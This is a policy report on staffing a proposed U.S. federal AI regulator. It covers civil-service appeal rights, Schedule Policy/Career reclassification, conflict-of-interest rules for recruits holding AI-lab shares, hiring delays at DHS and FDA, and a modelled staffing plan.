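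Lawsuits have not yet settled how far the president's power to exclude staff from union bargaining goes. A judge restored bargaining for staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs, but her order was on hold pending an appeal in November, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge*. If a drafter wants the regulator's staff to keep a union, the bill has to exempt them from that power.

### Who can appeal a dismissal

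A clause that exempts the agency only from the laws on appointment and pay leaves the dismissal procedures in force. To dismiss an employee who has served the qualifying period, the agency must normally give 30 days' written notice with its reasons, consider the employee's reply and issue a written decision. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes over federal employment and can order reinstatement with back pay if the agency fails to prove its case.

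Whistleblowers can also go to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals and other prohibited practices. The table shows the rules that usually apply to permanent staff. The last row covers career staff whom the president has placed in a new category of policy posts.

| Employee | Right to appeal a dismissal | Who investigates reprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive service | After one year | Office of Special Counsel |
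| Excepted service, with veterans' preference | After one year | Office of Special Counsel |
| Excepted service, without it | After two years | Office of Special Counsel |
| Schedule Policy/Career | None | The employee's own agency |

The two-year wait would affect a new center most, because nearly all its exempt experts would be new. If the center opened in 2027, few of them could appeal a dismissal before 2029, apart from veterans and people who came from similar federal jobs. The government dismissed about 25,000 recent hires in 2025 and was still defending that decision in August 2026 (Atkins (2026), in *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*). An expert on a two-year term, without veterans' preference, would never gain the right to appeal. Congress could shorten the wait to one year for everyone at the center without slowing appointments.

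An employee who appeals may wait years for a final decision. The board's members decide appeals from its administrative judges' rulings, and from January 2017 to March 2022 there were too few members to decide any. Such delays matter more if employees must wait for the board before they can sue. *Laid-Off Workers Can't Sue Amid Board Appeal, Feds Say* (Koo, 2026) reports that more than 300 former federal workers have sued over layoffs they call politically motivated, and that the government argues they must finish the administrative process first.

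### How FAA employees lost their appeals

Staff can lose a right without Congress repealing it by name. The November 1995 law that exempted the FAA kept a short list of title 5 provisions in force for the agency's staff but omitted appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

When the new system began on April 1, 1996, FAA employees therefore lost their statutory right to appeal a dismissal to the board. The agency offered an internal appeal procedure instead. The list included the ban on reprisal against whistleblowers but did not mention the provisions for investigating reprisals and enforcing the ban.

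Congress had also left most of the law on collective bargaining off the list, but it restored bargaining in March 1996, before the new system took effect. It did not restore appeals until April 2000, when it let FAA employees appeal any action they could have appealed on March 31, 1996, the last day of the old system. It also added the missing enforcement provisions for whistleblowers at that time.

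The agency had not needed to remove the appeal provisions to recruit controllers or engineers. These provisions apply after an agency decides to dismiss someone, so removing them could speed up dismissal but not hiring. Removing them might make a manager more willing to take a risk on an unusual candidate, but the trial period already allows for that.

Something similar happened at the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers. In 2001 Congress let the agency's head hire, discipline and fire screeners and set their pay and conditions, regardless of any other law. In *Conyers v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2004), a federal appeals court held that this provision barred a rejected applicant for a screening job from bringing veterans' preference and whistleblower claims to the board. Congress extended whistleblower protection to the agency's staff in 2012.

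The AI center bills are much safer than either law because their clause lifts the rules only on the subjects it lists, and dismissal is not among them. The risk lies in later amendments. If a committee replaced the list with "notwithstanding title 5," or added "discipline" and "terms of employment" to it, the change would look minor but could remove every right in the first three rows of the table.

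### Schedule Policy/Career

Even if the rules are carefully worded, an employee can lose appeal rights if the government decides that the job shapes policy. Title 5 excludes posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character" from the main dismissal procedures. For decades presidents used this exclusion mainly for political appointees. In October 2020 President Trump created Schedule F by executive order to apply the exclusion to career staff. President Biden revoked the order before any agency had carried it out, and Trump revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career.

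The final rule that OPM issued in February took effect on March 9 (OPM, 2026). Staff in the schedule keep their career jobs, and agencies still hire them on merit, but managers can dismiss them at will. *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) explains that they receive no advance written notice, no documented performance improvement plan and no chance to respond. They also lose access to the Office of Special Counsel. Their own agencies enforce the ban on prohibited personnel practices instead (OPM, 2026).

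The president's June 3 order moved just under 8,000 posts into the schedule, 97% of them at grade 15 or higher, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. The posts include program managers, regulation writers, and attorneys who help set agency policy. OPM had earlier estimated that about 50,000 posts could move.

The White House order lists the posts by agency. At NIST, it covers four position descriptions, all for policy advisers rather than scientists or evaluators. At the Bureau of Industry and Security, it covers export policy analysts and their supervisors, probably Commerce's closest match to the people who would write AI rules. At the Patent Office, it covers many attorneys and several advisers on patent examination policy, even though that office controls its own hiring.

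The list may grow. An administration official told reporters in June that there were no current plans to add posts, but WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026) noted that the administration had not ruled it out. By August the State Department was looking for more jobs to convert (Heckman (2026), in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). More than 50 Democratic lawmakers have asked for better records because there is so little public documentation that the order's full reach is hard to establish (Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*).

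#### How it could reach an AI regulator

People who draft rules would be the easiest to add. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) finds that the administration reads the statutory phrase more broadly than its predecessors did, so it can cover anyone "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with proposed regulations." An analyst who wrote the FRONTIER Act's regulations on safety plans would plainly fit that description.

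Evaluators who design tests and report the results do not make policy in the ordinary sense, but in a small office they would probably also comment on draft rules. An evaluator who recommended suspending a model in a report might also count as advocating a policy. The June order already covers some jobs that involve AI, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*.

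A new office would start with few or no posts listed in the order's appendix. OPM told personnel directors that the order applies to a post only if its title, its part of the agency and its position description number match the appendix. To add a post, the Secretary of Commerce would send OPM's director a written explanation, the director would make a recommendation, and the president would decide. A NIST policy adviser whose listed post moved to the new office would remain an at-will employee, because the order still applies to a post after a reorganization.

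Staff hired under a statutory exemption could lose their appeal rights by a shorter route, which the AI center bills do not address. Section 7511 of title 5 lets the head of the agency, as well as the president, determine that a job has a policy character if a statute excepts it from the competitive service. The Secretary could therefore probably remove an exempt expert's appeal rights without an executive order or OPM's agreement. The expert might keep access to the Office of Special Counsel. Title 5 denies that access to people whose jobs are excepted because of their policy character, whereas Congress would have excepted these jobs to make recruitment easier. A hiring exemption could make evaluators easier to dismiss than colleagues hired through open competition, even if it has no provision on dismissal.

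#### The legal challenges

Unions and advocacy groups have challenged the schedule, and two of their lawsuits were active in June 2026. Much of the dispute concerns the word "necessary" in Title 5, which lets the president make necessary exceptions to the competitive service. The challengers argue that a court can review whether moving thousands of career posts is necessary. In *NTEU v. Horner*, which the Congressional Research Service discusses, a federal appeals court rejected an earlier reclassification because OPM had not supported its claim about the cost of new examinations.

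OPM replies that it has explained its reasons at length this time. It also points out that the president now moves the posts himself, and that he is not an "agency" under the law that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. The courts will also have to decide what the statute's words about policy mean. They no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but it is uncertain how that change applies when the reading appears in a presidential order.

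A ruling against the schedule would not end the risk, because the administration has also dismissed career staff directly under the president's Article II constitutional powers. Judge Jesse Furman held in October 2026 that such firings violate civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). That was a trial court decision, and the Supreme Court left open the question of protection for career staff in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

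### Accountability and independent findings

The administration argues that voters elect a president to carry out a program, and that senior officials who can block it without fear of dismissal weaken democratic control. The White House order cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, says the schedule involves no loyalty tests, does not interfere with whistleblower protections and cannot be used for mass layoffs. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* reports that layoff procedures do remain in force.

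Those surveys record what supervisors believe, which may differ from what the law allows. They still point to a real problem, because a manager who expects a dismissal to fail will often not attempt one. At an AI regulator, a senior official who opposed the president's policy could delay a rule for months by asking for more analysis. A president who had campaigned on lighter or stricter regulation could fairly complain about such a delay.

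Opponents expect staff to keep quiet about waste and abuse once they can lose their jobs without a stated reason. *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (National Law Review, 2026) objects that an agency's head or general counsel would rule on reprisal complaints against the same agency. The general counsel may be a political appointee, and each agency can write its own procedure. So Kupor's assurance about whistleblowers depends on how fairly each department investigates itself.

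Suppose an evaluator at the AI center finds that a new model gives serious help to cyberattackers, a week after the Secretary praised the company that built it. To dismiss an evaluator with full appeal rights, the department must give a reason and prove it. An evaluator in Schedule Policy/Career could be dismissed the same day, and a complaint of reprisal would go to Commerce's own lawyers. Even if the department never dismissed anyone for such a finding, the evaluator would know that it could, and so would companies and foreign governments deciding how far to trust a favorable result.

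The accountability argument is strong for the few people who advise on what the rules should be, and weak for those who measure what a model can do. A president may change the policy on dangerous models, but the test result should be the same under any president. Congress could divide the two groups in the statute. The Congressional Research Service lists defining the policy terms and limiting reclassification among Congress's options, and a clause for an AI regulator could do both:

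> A position whose main duties are to test AI systems, report the results or assess the technical work of others is not of a confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character. No official may treat it as having that character under sections 2302, 4303 or 7511 of title 5. Commenting on a draft rule does not give the position that character.

The clause does not protect rule drafters, a concession a sponsor may need to make to win the president's signature. Congress could protect them too by letting the president reclassify only posts whose holders supervise others and report directly to a political appointee.

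### Recruits who own shares in AI companies

Financial interests can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Section 208 of title 18, a criminal law, forbids federal employees to work personally and substantially on a "particular matter" if they know that it will directly and predictably affect their own finances. The interests of a spouse, a minor child and certain other parties count as the employee's own, as do those of a company that has promised the employee a job or is negotiating one. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a willful violation.

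A "particular matter" can be the evaluation of one company's model, a license or an enforcement case. It can also be a rule aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies, such as the developers of the most powerful models. Someone with shares in one laboratory therefore cannot avoid a conflict of interest just by not working on that laboratory's models. Working on the emergency suspension of a rival's product could also create a conflict, if the suspension would predictably raise the value of the shares.

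The main ways to comply are to sell the shares, stay out of the affected work (recusal), or obtain a waiver. The agency can require a sale if recusal would keep the employee from central parts of the job. Government-wide rules exempt small holdings of publicly traded stock, up to $15,000 for matters that involve specific parties, but the exemption does not cover shares in private companies.

#### An engineer with $2 million in unsold shares

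Suppose an engineer leaves a privately held laboratory to join the AI center. The engineer owns vested shares in the laboratory that cost $200,000 and are now worth $2 million, and would have received more stock by staying.

If the engineer simply sells, the $1.8 million gain could bring a federal tax bill of about $428,000, at the top rate of 23.8% for long-term gains. Congress allows people to defer this tax when conflict rules require the sale. To qualify, the engineer must obtain a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, before selling, and must put the whole $2 million into Treasury securities or approved diversified funds within 60 days after the sale. The tax on the gain is then not due until the engineer sells the new investment. Stock that the tax law treats as wages when it vests does not qualify.

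Even with the certificate, the engineer may be unable to sell the shares, because private companies usually restrict who may buy them and many employees can sell only when the company arranges an offer. Until the shares are sold, the engineer must stay out of the old employer's evaluations and probably out of the center's rules for frontier developers. The remaining work might be building general test software, researching measurement methods and training other staff. A blind trust would not help, since the engineer would still know what was in it.

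If the shares gained 50% over a two-year stay, the engineer would also miss out on $1 million, minus whatever the new investments earned. By comparison, the engineer in the earlier pay example would give up about $295,000 in base pay over two years at the bills' ceiling. For someone with a large stake, having to sell could matter far more than the salary Congress has worked to raise. If the shares fell instead, selling would have spared the engineer a loss.

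Under the Tech Force's arrangement, staff take unpaid leave from their companies while still holding unvested stock. This would add a second conflict of interest, because the right to return to a job at the laboratory counts as a financial interest even for someone who owns no shares.

The official who appoints the engineer can grant a waiver if the holding is too small to affect the engineer's work, but that is hard to argue for a $2 million holding. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, a venture investor advising it on AI, and drew heavy criticism. A regulator that granted an evaluator such a waiver would give the company being evaluated an easy reason to challenge any adverse finding.

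#### The old employer and the next one

Even after selling the shares, the engineer should generally stay out of evaluations and cases to which the laboratory is a party for a year after leaving it, unless the agency decides that the need for the engineer outweighs the appearance of bias. A team of 15 can manage with these recusals if its members come from different places, but if six came from the same laboratory, only nine could work on that laboratory's models.

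Other limits apply after the engineer leaves government. Former employees may never represent a company before the government on a specific case that they worked on personally and substantially. The same ban applies for two years to cases that were under their official responsibility in their last year of service. Neither rule stops the engineer from joining an AI company the next day to do safety research. Both rules are in addition to the one-year limit on contacting the old department, which applies to people on the higher exempt salaries.

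Staff outside the General Schedule who earn more than roughly $150,000 must also file public reports of their assets and income, while most General Schedule employees file confidential reports or none. An evaluator above that threshold who sold shares in a laboratory would have to disclose the sale publicly. Some candidates will dislike this, but it helps outsiders check that the conflict-of-interest rules are working.

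### Whether to bar people from the laboratories

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill for Congress, would have created a separate agency to regulate frontier AI. In *RTFB*, the commentator thezvi read it as barring senior staff from owning AI-related stocks or having worked at a frontier laboratory in the past three years. After leaving, they could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation." He shared the concern about people moving between regulators and companies but worried that the rule was too harsh.

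A ban on past employment addresses conflicts of interest that remain after an official sells their shares, such as ties to former colleagues, loyalty to a company's approach and the hope of being hired back. Competitors may also hesitate to give an unreleased model to someone who worked for their main rival last month, even though it is a crime for officials to leak trade secrets.

But three years is a long time in this field. A researcher who left a frontier laboratory in January 2027 could not take a senior post until January 2030. The AI center in the June draft would have closed three years after enactment, so nobody working at a frontier laboratory when it became law could have held a senior post there. A ban on all AI-related stock would also cover large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, which its supporters may not expect. It would need an exception for index funds.

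The America First Policy Institute makes the opposite argument, that AI experts from industry often hesitate to join the government because they would have to give up private income and sell most of their equity. The $2 million example makes this plausible, but the institute gives no figures for how many people decline federal jobs for this reason.

The proposed reserve of part-time experts would not solve the conflict. Section 208 applies to reservists if they are paid, but the tax relief on forced sales does not cover them, so a reservist who sold shares to do regulatory work would have to pay the tax immediately.

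How strict the conflict-of-interest rules should be depends mostly on the job. For the head of a regulator and the officials who grant licenses or recommend suspending a model, it is reasonable to ban AI shares and require a gap of one or two years after working for a company they regulate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration already bar many employees from owning shares in companies they regulate. Evaluators supply evidence but do not make the final decision, so it should usually be enough to require them to sell their shares, with tax relief, and recuse themselves from matters involving their old employer for a year. Few candidates outside the laboratories have tested a frontier model during its development, so barring everyone with ties to them would exclude some of the best applicants.

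Shares in a privately held laboratory need a special rule, because the regulator's employee cannot obey an order to sell within 90 days if the laboratory forbids the sale. A statute could require the employee to sell at the first opportunity the laboratory offers and to stay out of work affected by the conflict until then. It could also make the appointment conditional on the laboratory's written consent to a sale. That would give the laboratory some influence over whether its former employee could serve, so the regulator's head should be able to waive the condition.

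### Protections to restate in the statute

Specific legal limits on a parent department's power give staff something to enforce. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress limited the Department of Homeland Security's power over the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of the department. The department later directed FEMA to submit a plan to cut its staff by 50%, over objections from FEMA supervisors. Unions sued, and in September 2026 Judge Susan Illston ruled the plan unlawful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026). She found that the law left decisions on staffing levels to FEMA and barred the department from substantially reducing FEMA's functions. The case took many months, and thousands of employees had already left, so an agency with such a clause still needs a supportive secretary.

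The costs in the table are estimates for a center with a few dozen technical staff.

| Protection | What the statute should provide | Cost in speed or recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Merit selection | Ten days' public notice and a written expert assessment of finalists | Two or three weeks per search, less if one notice covers several posts |
| Veterans' preference | Preference for a veteran when candidates are about equal | Very little |
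| Ban on political tests and reprisal | Title 5's prohibited practices apply, with complaints to the Office of Special Counsel | None in hiring; managers must answer complaints |
| Appeal against dismissal | Appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board after one year | None in hiring; removing a poor performer takes longer |
| Protection from reclassification | Evaluation posts do not count as policy posts | None in hiring, and it may attract candidates; a president cannot quickly remove an obstructive evaluator |
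| Collective bargaining | Title 5's bargaining rules apply, and the president cannot exclude the office | Slower changes to working conditions, and probably opposition from the White House |
| Sale of AI company shares | A deadline to sell, with tax relief and a separate rule for private shares | High for candidates with large holdings, some of whom will decline |
| Recusal from a former employer | One year, with exceptions recorded in writing | Fewer evaluators available for some companies |
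| Limits on later work | The existing criminal rules, plus a longer ban on lobbying for senior officials | Small for engineers, larger for lawyers and policy staff |
| Control of staffing levels | The department cannot cut the regulator's funded posts without approval from Congress | None in hiring; the department has less room to save money |

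## Building the staff after the law passes

Even after Congress passes a well-drafted hiring exemption, an agency can take years to hire the first person under it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took almost seven years to launch the hiring system Congress authorized in 2014. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took about 14 months to make its first hires under a simpler hiring power. The FRONTIER Act would give a new AI office 180 days to write its first rules.

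### Homeland Security's cybersecurity hiring system

The 2014 law let DHS hire and pay cybersecurity staff outside large parts of title 5. DHS used it to design a complete replacement for the ordinary personnel system, which it set out in *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021). DHS tests a person's skills, bases the salary mainly on those skills and the market for them rather than on the grade of a job, and matches the person to an assignment.

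DHS first had to list the skills its cybersecurity work required, develop ways to test them, study the job market and build a salary structure. It also wrote new rules for performance reviews, bonuses and career development. According to DHS, running the system takes a team with expertise in pay design, labor markets and psychological testing, which few personnel offices have. Five years after the law passed, the department still had not finished the basic planning, and the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Needs to Improve Cybersecurity Workforce Planning* (2019) warned that DHS might not understand its future hiring and training needs.

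Public consultation did not cause the delay. Federal law lets agencies make rules about their own personnel without consulting the public, and DHS put its rule into effect in November 2021, six weeks before the comment period closed.

DHS expected to make 150 job offers in the system's first fiscal year. With about a month of that year left, it had hired about four people, according to Nextgov's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022). By the following April it had hired 80, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). By June 2024 it had made 345 offers and had 189 people at work, according to Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot, CIO says* (2024). The department still had almost 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies.

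Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief information officer, acknowledged that it had taken too long to launch the program and that early hiring was slower than expected. The first hire took six months, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*. The inspector general later counted several hundred hires since 2021, against an estimate of 2,000 (FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*).

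Commerce would have an easier task because the one-sentence clause in the AI center bills does not require a new personnel system, but there is a risk that officials would build one anyway.

### The Food and Drug Administration's scientific staff

The 21st Century Cures Act became law on December 13, 2016. It let FDA appoint scientific, technical and professional staff for its work on medical products without the usual competitive hiring process, and pay them up to $400,000. FDA began using the power in February 2018 and reported its first two hires to Congress that June (FDA (2018)).

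Much of the delay came from FDA's own preparations. A working group studied how other agencies used similar powers, and a steering committee chaired by the commissioner oversaw the design. FDA identified 38 occupations that the law covered and created nine pay bands. It then began with executives and supervisors in four centers. The agency also needed an exemption from President Trump's 2017 hiring freeze, according to Citeline's *The Freeze Thaws*.

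The number of FDA employees under the new pay system later grew quickly, from 379 at the end of fiscal 2020 to 1,150 in October 2021, according to GAO's *FDA Workforce* (2022). But an earlier FDA analysis found that most people in the system were existing staff who had moved from another pay system. The total therefore shows that FDA used the power, mostly to keep staff, but is weak evidence of recruiting. For the same reason, it can't be compared with FDA's estimate that the act's new duties would require about 200 more people over ten years.

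Delays continued after the system opened. Managers had to document why each candidate was "outstanding," and a review board had to approve salaries above the midpoint of several upper bands. Consultants found that some FDA centers had added their own restrictions, which slowed hiring further. The top non-executive salary was almost 37% above the General Schedule maximum, and the center that regulates vaccines and other biological products was reluctant to use the system because it feared it could not afford such salaries in the long term. FDA officials also told GAO that uneven use of the power was starting to create pay gaps and competition for staff between centers.

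The same act expanded a second hiring power, for up to 2,000 scientists across the health department. It was still unused in May 2020, according to GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2020). The department had issued regulations only that April and had not yet told its agencies how many places each would get. FDA expected to need up to six months after learning its share to select people. The comparison is imperfect because the second power covered several agencies, but it suggests that a bureau can start sooner if it does not have to wait for the department to divide up the places.

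### From enactment to the first offer

An AI office would need seven things before it could bring in its first exempt employee.

| Step | What Commerce needs | What usually delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | An appropriation, or permission to redirect existing money | An authorization provides no money, and temporary spending laws usually bar new programs |
| Delegation | A signed order stating who may appoint staff and set their pay | The department starts drafting after enactment, or adds approvals |
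| Internal rules | A short policy on who qualifies and how to record a decision | Officials design a complete personnel system |
| Pay bands | Three or four salary ranges, with a reason for each | A new salary study, or a board that reviews every offer |
| Assessment | A work test, interview questions and experts to judge the answers | The office has no experts yet |
| Human-resources staff | Two or three specialists who know the exemption | Generalists have to learn it alongside other hiring powers |
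| Vetting | A risk level for each post, and a clearance only where the work needs one | The office asks for a high clearance for everyone |

Commerce could do much of this while Congress is still debating the bill. It could draft the delegation, describe the jobs, choose salary ranges and borrow NIST evaluators to write the work test. NIST already uses pay bands and has a small exemption, so the department would not have to invent either. Congress could also remove the delegation step by giving the appointing power directly to the regulator's director.

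The Commerce Department has a poor record on workforce planning. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025) checked five departments against 15 planning practices, such as forecasting the skills they would need. Commerce fully met three, partly met three and did not meet nine. It had no cybersecurity workforce action plan and no measures of success. But good planning does not guarantee hires. DHS fully met 14 of the practices and still fell far short of its hiring estimate.

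### A staffing plan for 60 people

The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act requires the office to use ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, which means publishing a draft of each rule, inviting comments and responding to the important ones in the final version. Suppose the public gets 30 days to comment, the office takes 45 days to revise the rule, and White House reviewers spend 15 days each on the draft and the final version, although they can take up to 90. Those steps take 105 days, so the draft must be ready by day 75 for the office to finish by day 180.

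The plan below compares an office with no special authority, an office with 15 exempt posts and $20 million a year, and an office with unlimited exempt posts and $100 million a year. The July bill authorizes no money for staff, but the plan gives the office without an exemption $20 million so that the comparison is fair. The other assumptions are:

- The office needs 32 technical staff and 28 lawyers, rule writers, managers and administrators.
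- An ordinary employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overhead. An exempt expert at the bills' pay ceiling costs $350,000.
- Ordinary posts open 30 days after enactment and take 101 days to fill, the government-wide average.
- Exempt posts open after 60 days and take 66 days to fill, of which 20 are for choosing a candidate and 46 for vetting, paperwork and notice to a previous employer.
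- The office opens eight technical posts and seven others every 30 days, in four rounds.
- It fills all the non-technical posts, half of the ordinary technical posts and three-quarters of the exempt ones.

The 50% figure matches the earlier record of technical jobs on USAJOBS. The 75% figure is a guess about the effect of higher pay and direct recruitment.

| | No special authority | 15 exempt posts, $20 million | No cap, $100 million |
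|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost of 60 staff | 60 × $250,000 = $15.0 million | (15 × $350,000) + (45 × $250,000) = $16.5 million | (32 × $350,000) + (28 × $250,000) = $18.2 million |
| Left for computing and other costs | $5.0 million | $3.5 million | $81.8 million |
| First technical recruits start | Day 131 | Day 126 | Day 126 |
| Staff on day 180 | 14 + 8 = 22 | 14 + 12 = 26 | 14 + 12 = 26 |
| Staff after all four rounds | 28 + 16 = 44 | 28 + 21 = 49 | 28 + 24 = 52 |

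The staff rows list non-technical staff first and technical staff second. Only recruits from the first two rounds would start by day 180, whichever rules applied. Those rounds would provide 14 non-technical staff and 16 technical searches, enough to hire eight technical staff under the ordinary rules or 12 under an exemption. Over four rounds, the capped office would fill its 15 exempt posts through 20 searches and hire six more people through 12 ordinary searches.

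None of the three offices would have any new recruits by day 75, when the draft rules were due. The cap would make no difference by day 180 either, because the office could not hire 15 experts that quickly. It would matter later, as the office tried to fill its remaining technical posts. Filling them would still be urgent, because large developers would have to publish their safety plans and complete their first compliance audits within about a year of enactment.

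For a 60-person office, the larger budget would mostly pay for computing and testing, since $20 million would cover salaries in all three versions. If every employee cost $50,000 more, the totals would rise to $18.0 million, $19.5 million and $21.2 million. The capped office, at $19.5 million, would have $500,000 left for everything else, which would not pay for much model testing.

The next table changes one hiring assumption at a time and gives the number of staff on day 180.

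| Change | No special authority | 15 exempt posts | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| Commerce finishes all preparation before enactment | 33 | 38 | 45 |
| Exempt searches succeed only half the time | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Vetting takes 60 more days for technical staff | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| The office waits 14 months for the exemption, as FDA did | 22 | 14 | 14 |

Early preparation helps more than the exemption does. A well-prepared office under the ordinary rules would have 33 people on day 180, seven more than an exempt office that started preparing after enactment. Until the exemption is ready, an office should use direct hire for its technical jobs, because waiting to fill them could leave it worse off than an office with no exemption.

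Even these numbers overstate how much the recruits could do. A 2012 review by the Partnership for Public Service, which GAO cites, found that new scientific and technical staff at FDA could need one to three years to get up to speed. An evaluator who joined the AI office on day 126 would have 54 days before the final rules were due.

### Who could write the first rules

The office would have to borrow the people who draft its rules. A team of 12 might include five lawyers and rule writers from elsewhere in Commerce, four CAISI evaluators and three university researchers. Because no recruits would be on the payroll for the first four months, about $5 million of the first year's salary budget would be available for temporary help, if Congress had appropriated the money by then.

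Detailing employees from other Commerce bureaus is the quickest way to staff the office, because the Secretary can move them without a new hiring action. But their home bureaus may offer whoever they can most easily spare, and may ask for them back when the office most needs them. Detailees also know their next promotion probably depends on their home bureau. The office should get a written commitment that detailees will stay until it issues the final rules.

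Contractors could sort public comments, build test software and run evaluations, but a firm that understands frontier models may also work for the companies that build them. A new contract can take months to award, so the office would probably need to use one that Commerce already has. The office should require the firm to disclose its AI clients. It should also require the firm to hand over the code and test results, or the office could end up paying the same firm again to explain them.

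CAISI's employees would be the most useful because they have already tested models and worked with developers, but moving them would also do the most damage elsewhere. CAISI's budget would cover at most 40 people, so taking ten would remove at least a quarter of its staff. Developers that share models with CAISI voluntarily might share less if they expected its evaluators to return as regulators. A permanent move out of NIST could take employees out of its pay bands, and an expert hired under NIST's special authority might lose the legal basis for a higher salary. A six-month detail with a right to return would avoid most of these problems. If Congress preferred a permanent transfer, it could protect the employees' pay in the statute.

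Temporary help can also hide a failure to recruit permanent staff. If detailees and contractors were still doing most of the technical work after a year, the office would look better staffed than it was.

### How a sunset affects recruitment

A slow start uses up part of a temporary hiring power. At FDA's pace, the AI center in the June draft would have made its first hires 14 months into its three-year life, leaving them at most 22 months of work. The center could not have promised any recruit two years, because it would have had to hire them by month 12.

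At the faster pace in the staffing plan, the first exempt experts would arrive after about four months, leaving eight months to offer two-year jobs. Under H.R. 9363's five-year sunset, the same center would have 32 months to offer them, or 22 months at FDA's pace. DHS took longer to open its system than the hiring powers in any of the AI bills would last.

A sunset also makes it harder to keep people. In the last year before the power expires, those with the best outside offers can leave first, and the center can guarantee their replacements only a few months of work. If Congress waits until the final weeks to renew the power, the team may already have left.

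Congress could start the sunset period on the date of the first exempt appointment, or one year after enactment if that came sooner. The one-year limit would stop a department from extending the power by not using it. For a five-year power, Congress could require a full report after three years, which would leave time to renew the power before staff began to look for other jobs.

### What to measure

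FDA judged its new hiring power mainly by whether staff stayed. Retention improved after 2018, but officials admitted to GAO that economic uncertainty and pandemic telework might also explain this. FDA did not compare results across its hiring powers. An AI office should compare exempt and ordinary hires who do similar work, to tell whether the exemption caused any improvement.

Agencies also need to measure time-to-hire in the same way. Government Executive (2024) reported that different parts of DHS started the clock at different points. An AI office should start it when a manager first asks to fill a post. Retention figures also need careful reading. ExecutiveGov gives a two-year retention rate of 94% for the DHS system, but DHS had hired only about four people through it by August 2022, so very few could have served two years when Hysen cited the figure.

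The thresholds below are starting points for a small office. With 15 exempt staff, two or three departures can change a percentage sharply, so Congress should ask for the numbers and the reasons behind them.

| Measure | How to count it | Sign of failure | Possible sign of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to hire | Median days from the manager's request to the first day of work, with failed searches listed separately | After a year, exempt hiring is no faster than direct hire | The office makes some appointments within days and keeps no record of an assessment |
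| Acceptance rate | Accepted offers as a share of all offers, with reasons for refusals | Fewer than half of candidates accept | Almost everyone gets the maximum salary, with no evidence of other offers |
| Departures | Share of recruits who leave within 12 and 24 months, with reasons | More than a fifth leave in the first year | Several evaluators leave or lose their jobs after reporting unwelcome results |
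| Technical posts filled | Employees in funded technical posts, without detailees or contractors and with transfers listed separately | Fewer than half of the posts are filled after a year | People in exempt posts do little or no technical work |

A special pay program can end up paying people it was not meant for, as happened at DHS's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, CISA spent more than $138 million on bonuses to keep cybersecurity staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG*. FEDmanager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA* reports that at least 240 ineligible employees in a support office received $21,000 to $25,000 a year. The inspector general found that CISA had widened eligibility without writing detailed procedures and had not managed the program centrally, according to The Record. The inspector general also questioned $1.4 million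 in back pay to 348 employees.

That audit began only after a hotline complaint in 2023. Commerce's inspector general could check for the same problem every year, which would take little work for an office with 15 exempt posts. The check would compare each exempt employee's actual duties with the reasons recorded for the appointment.
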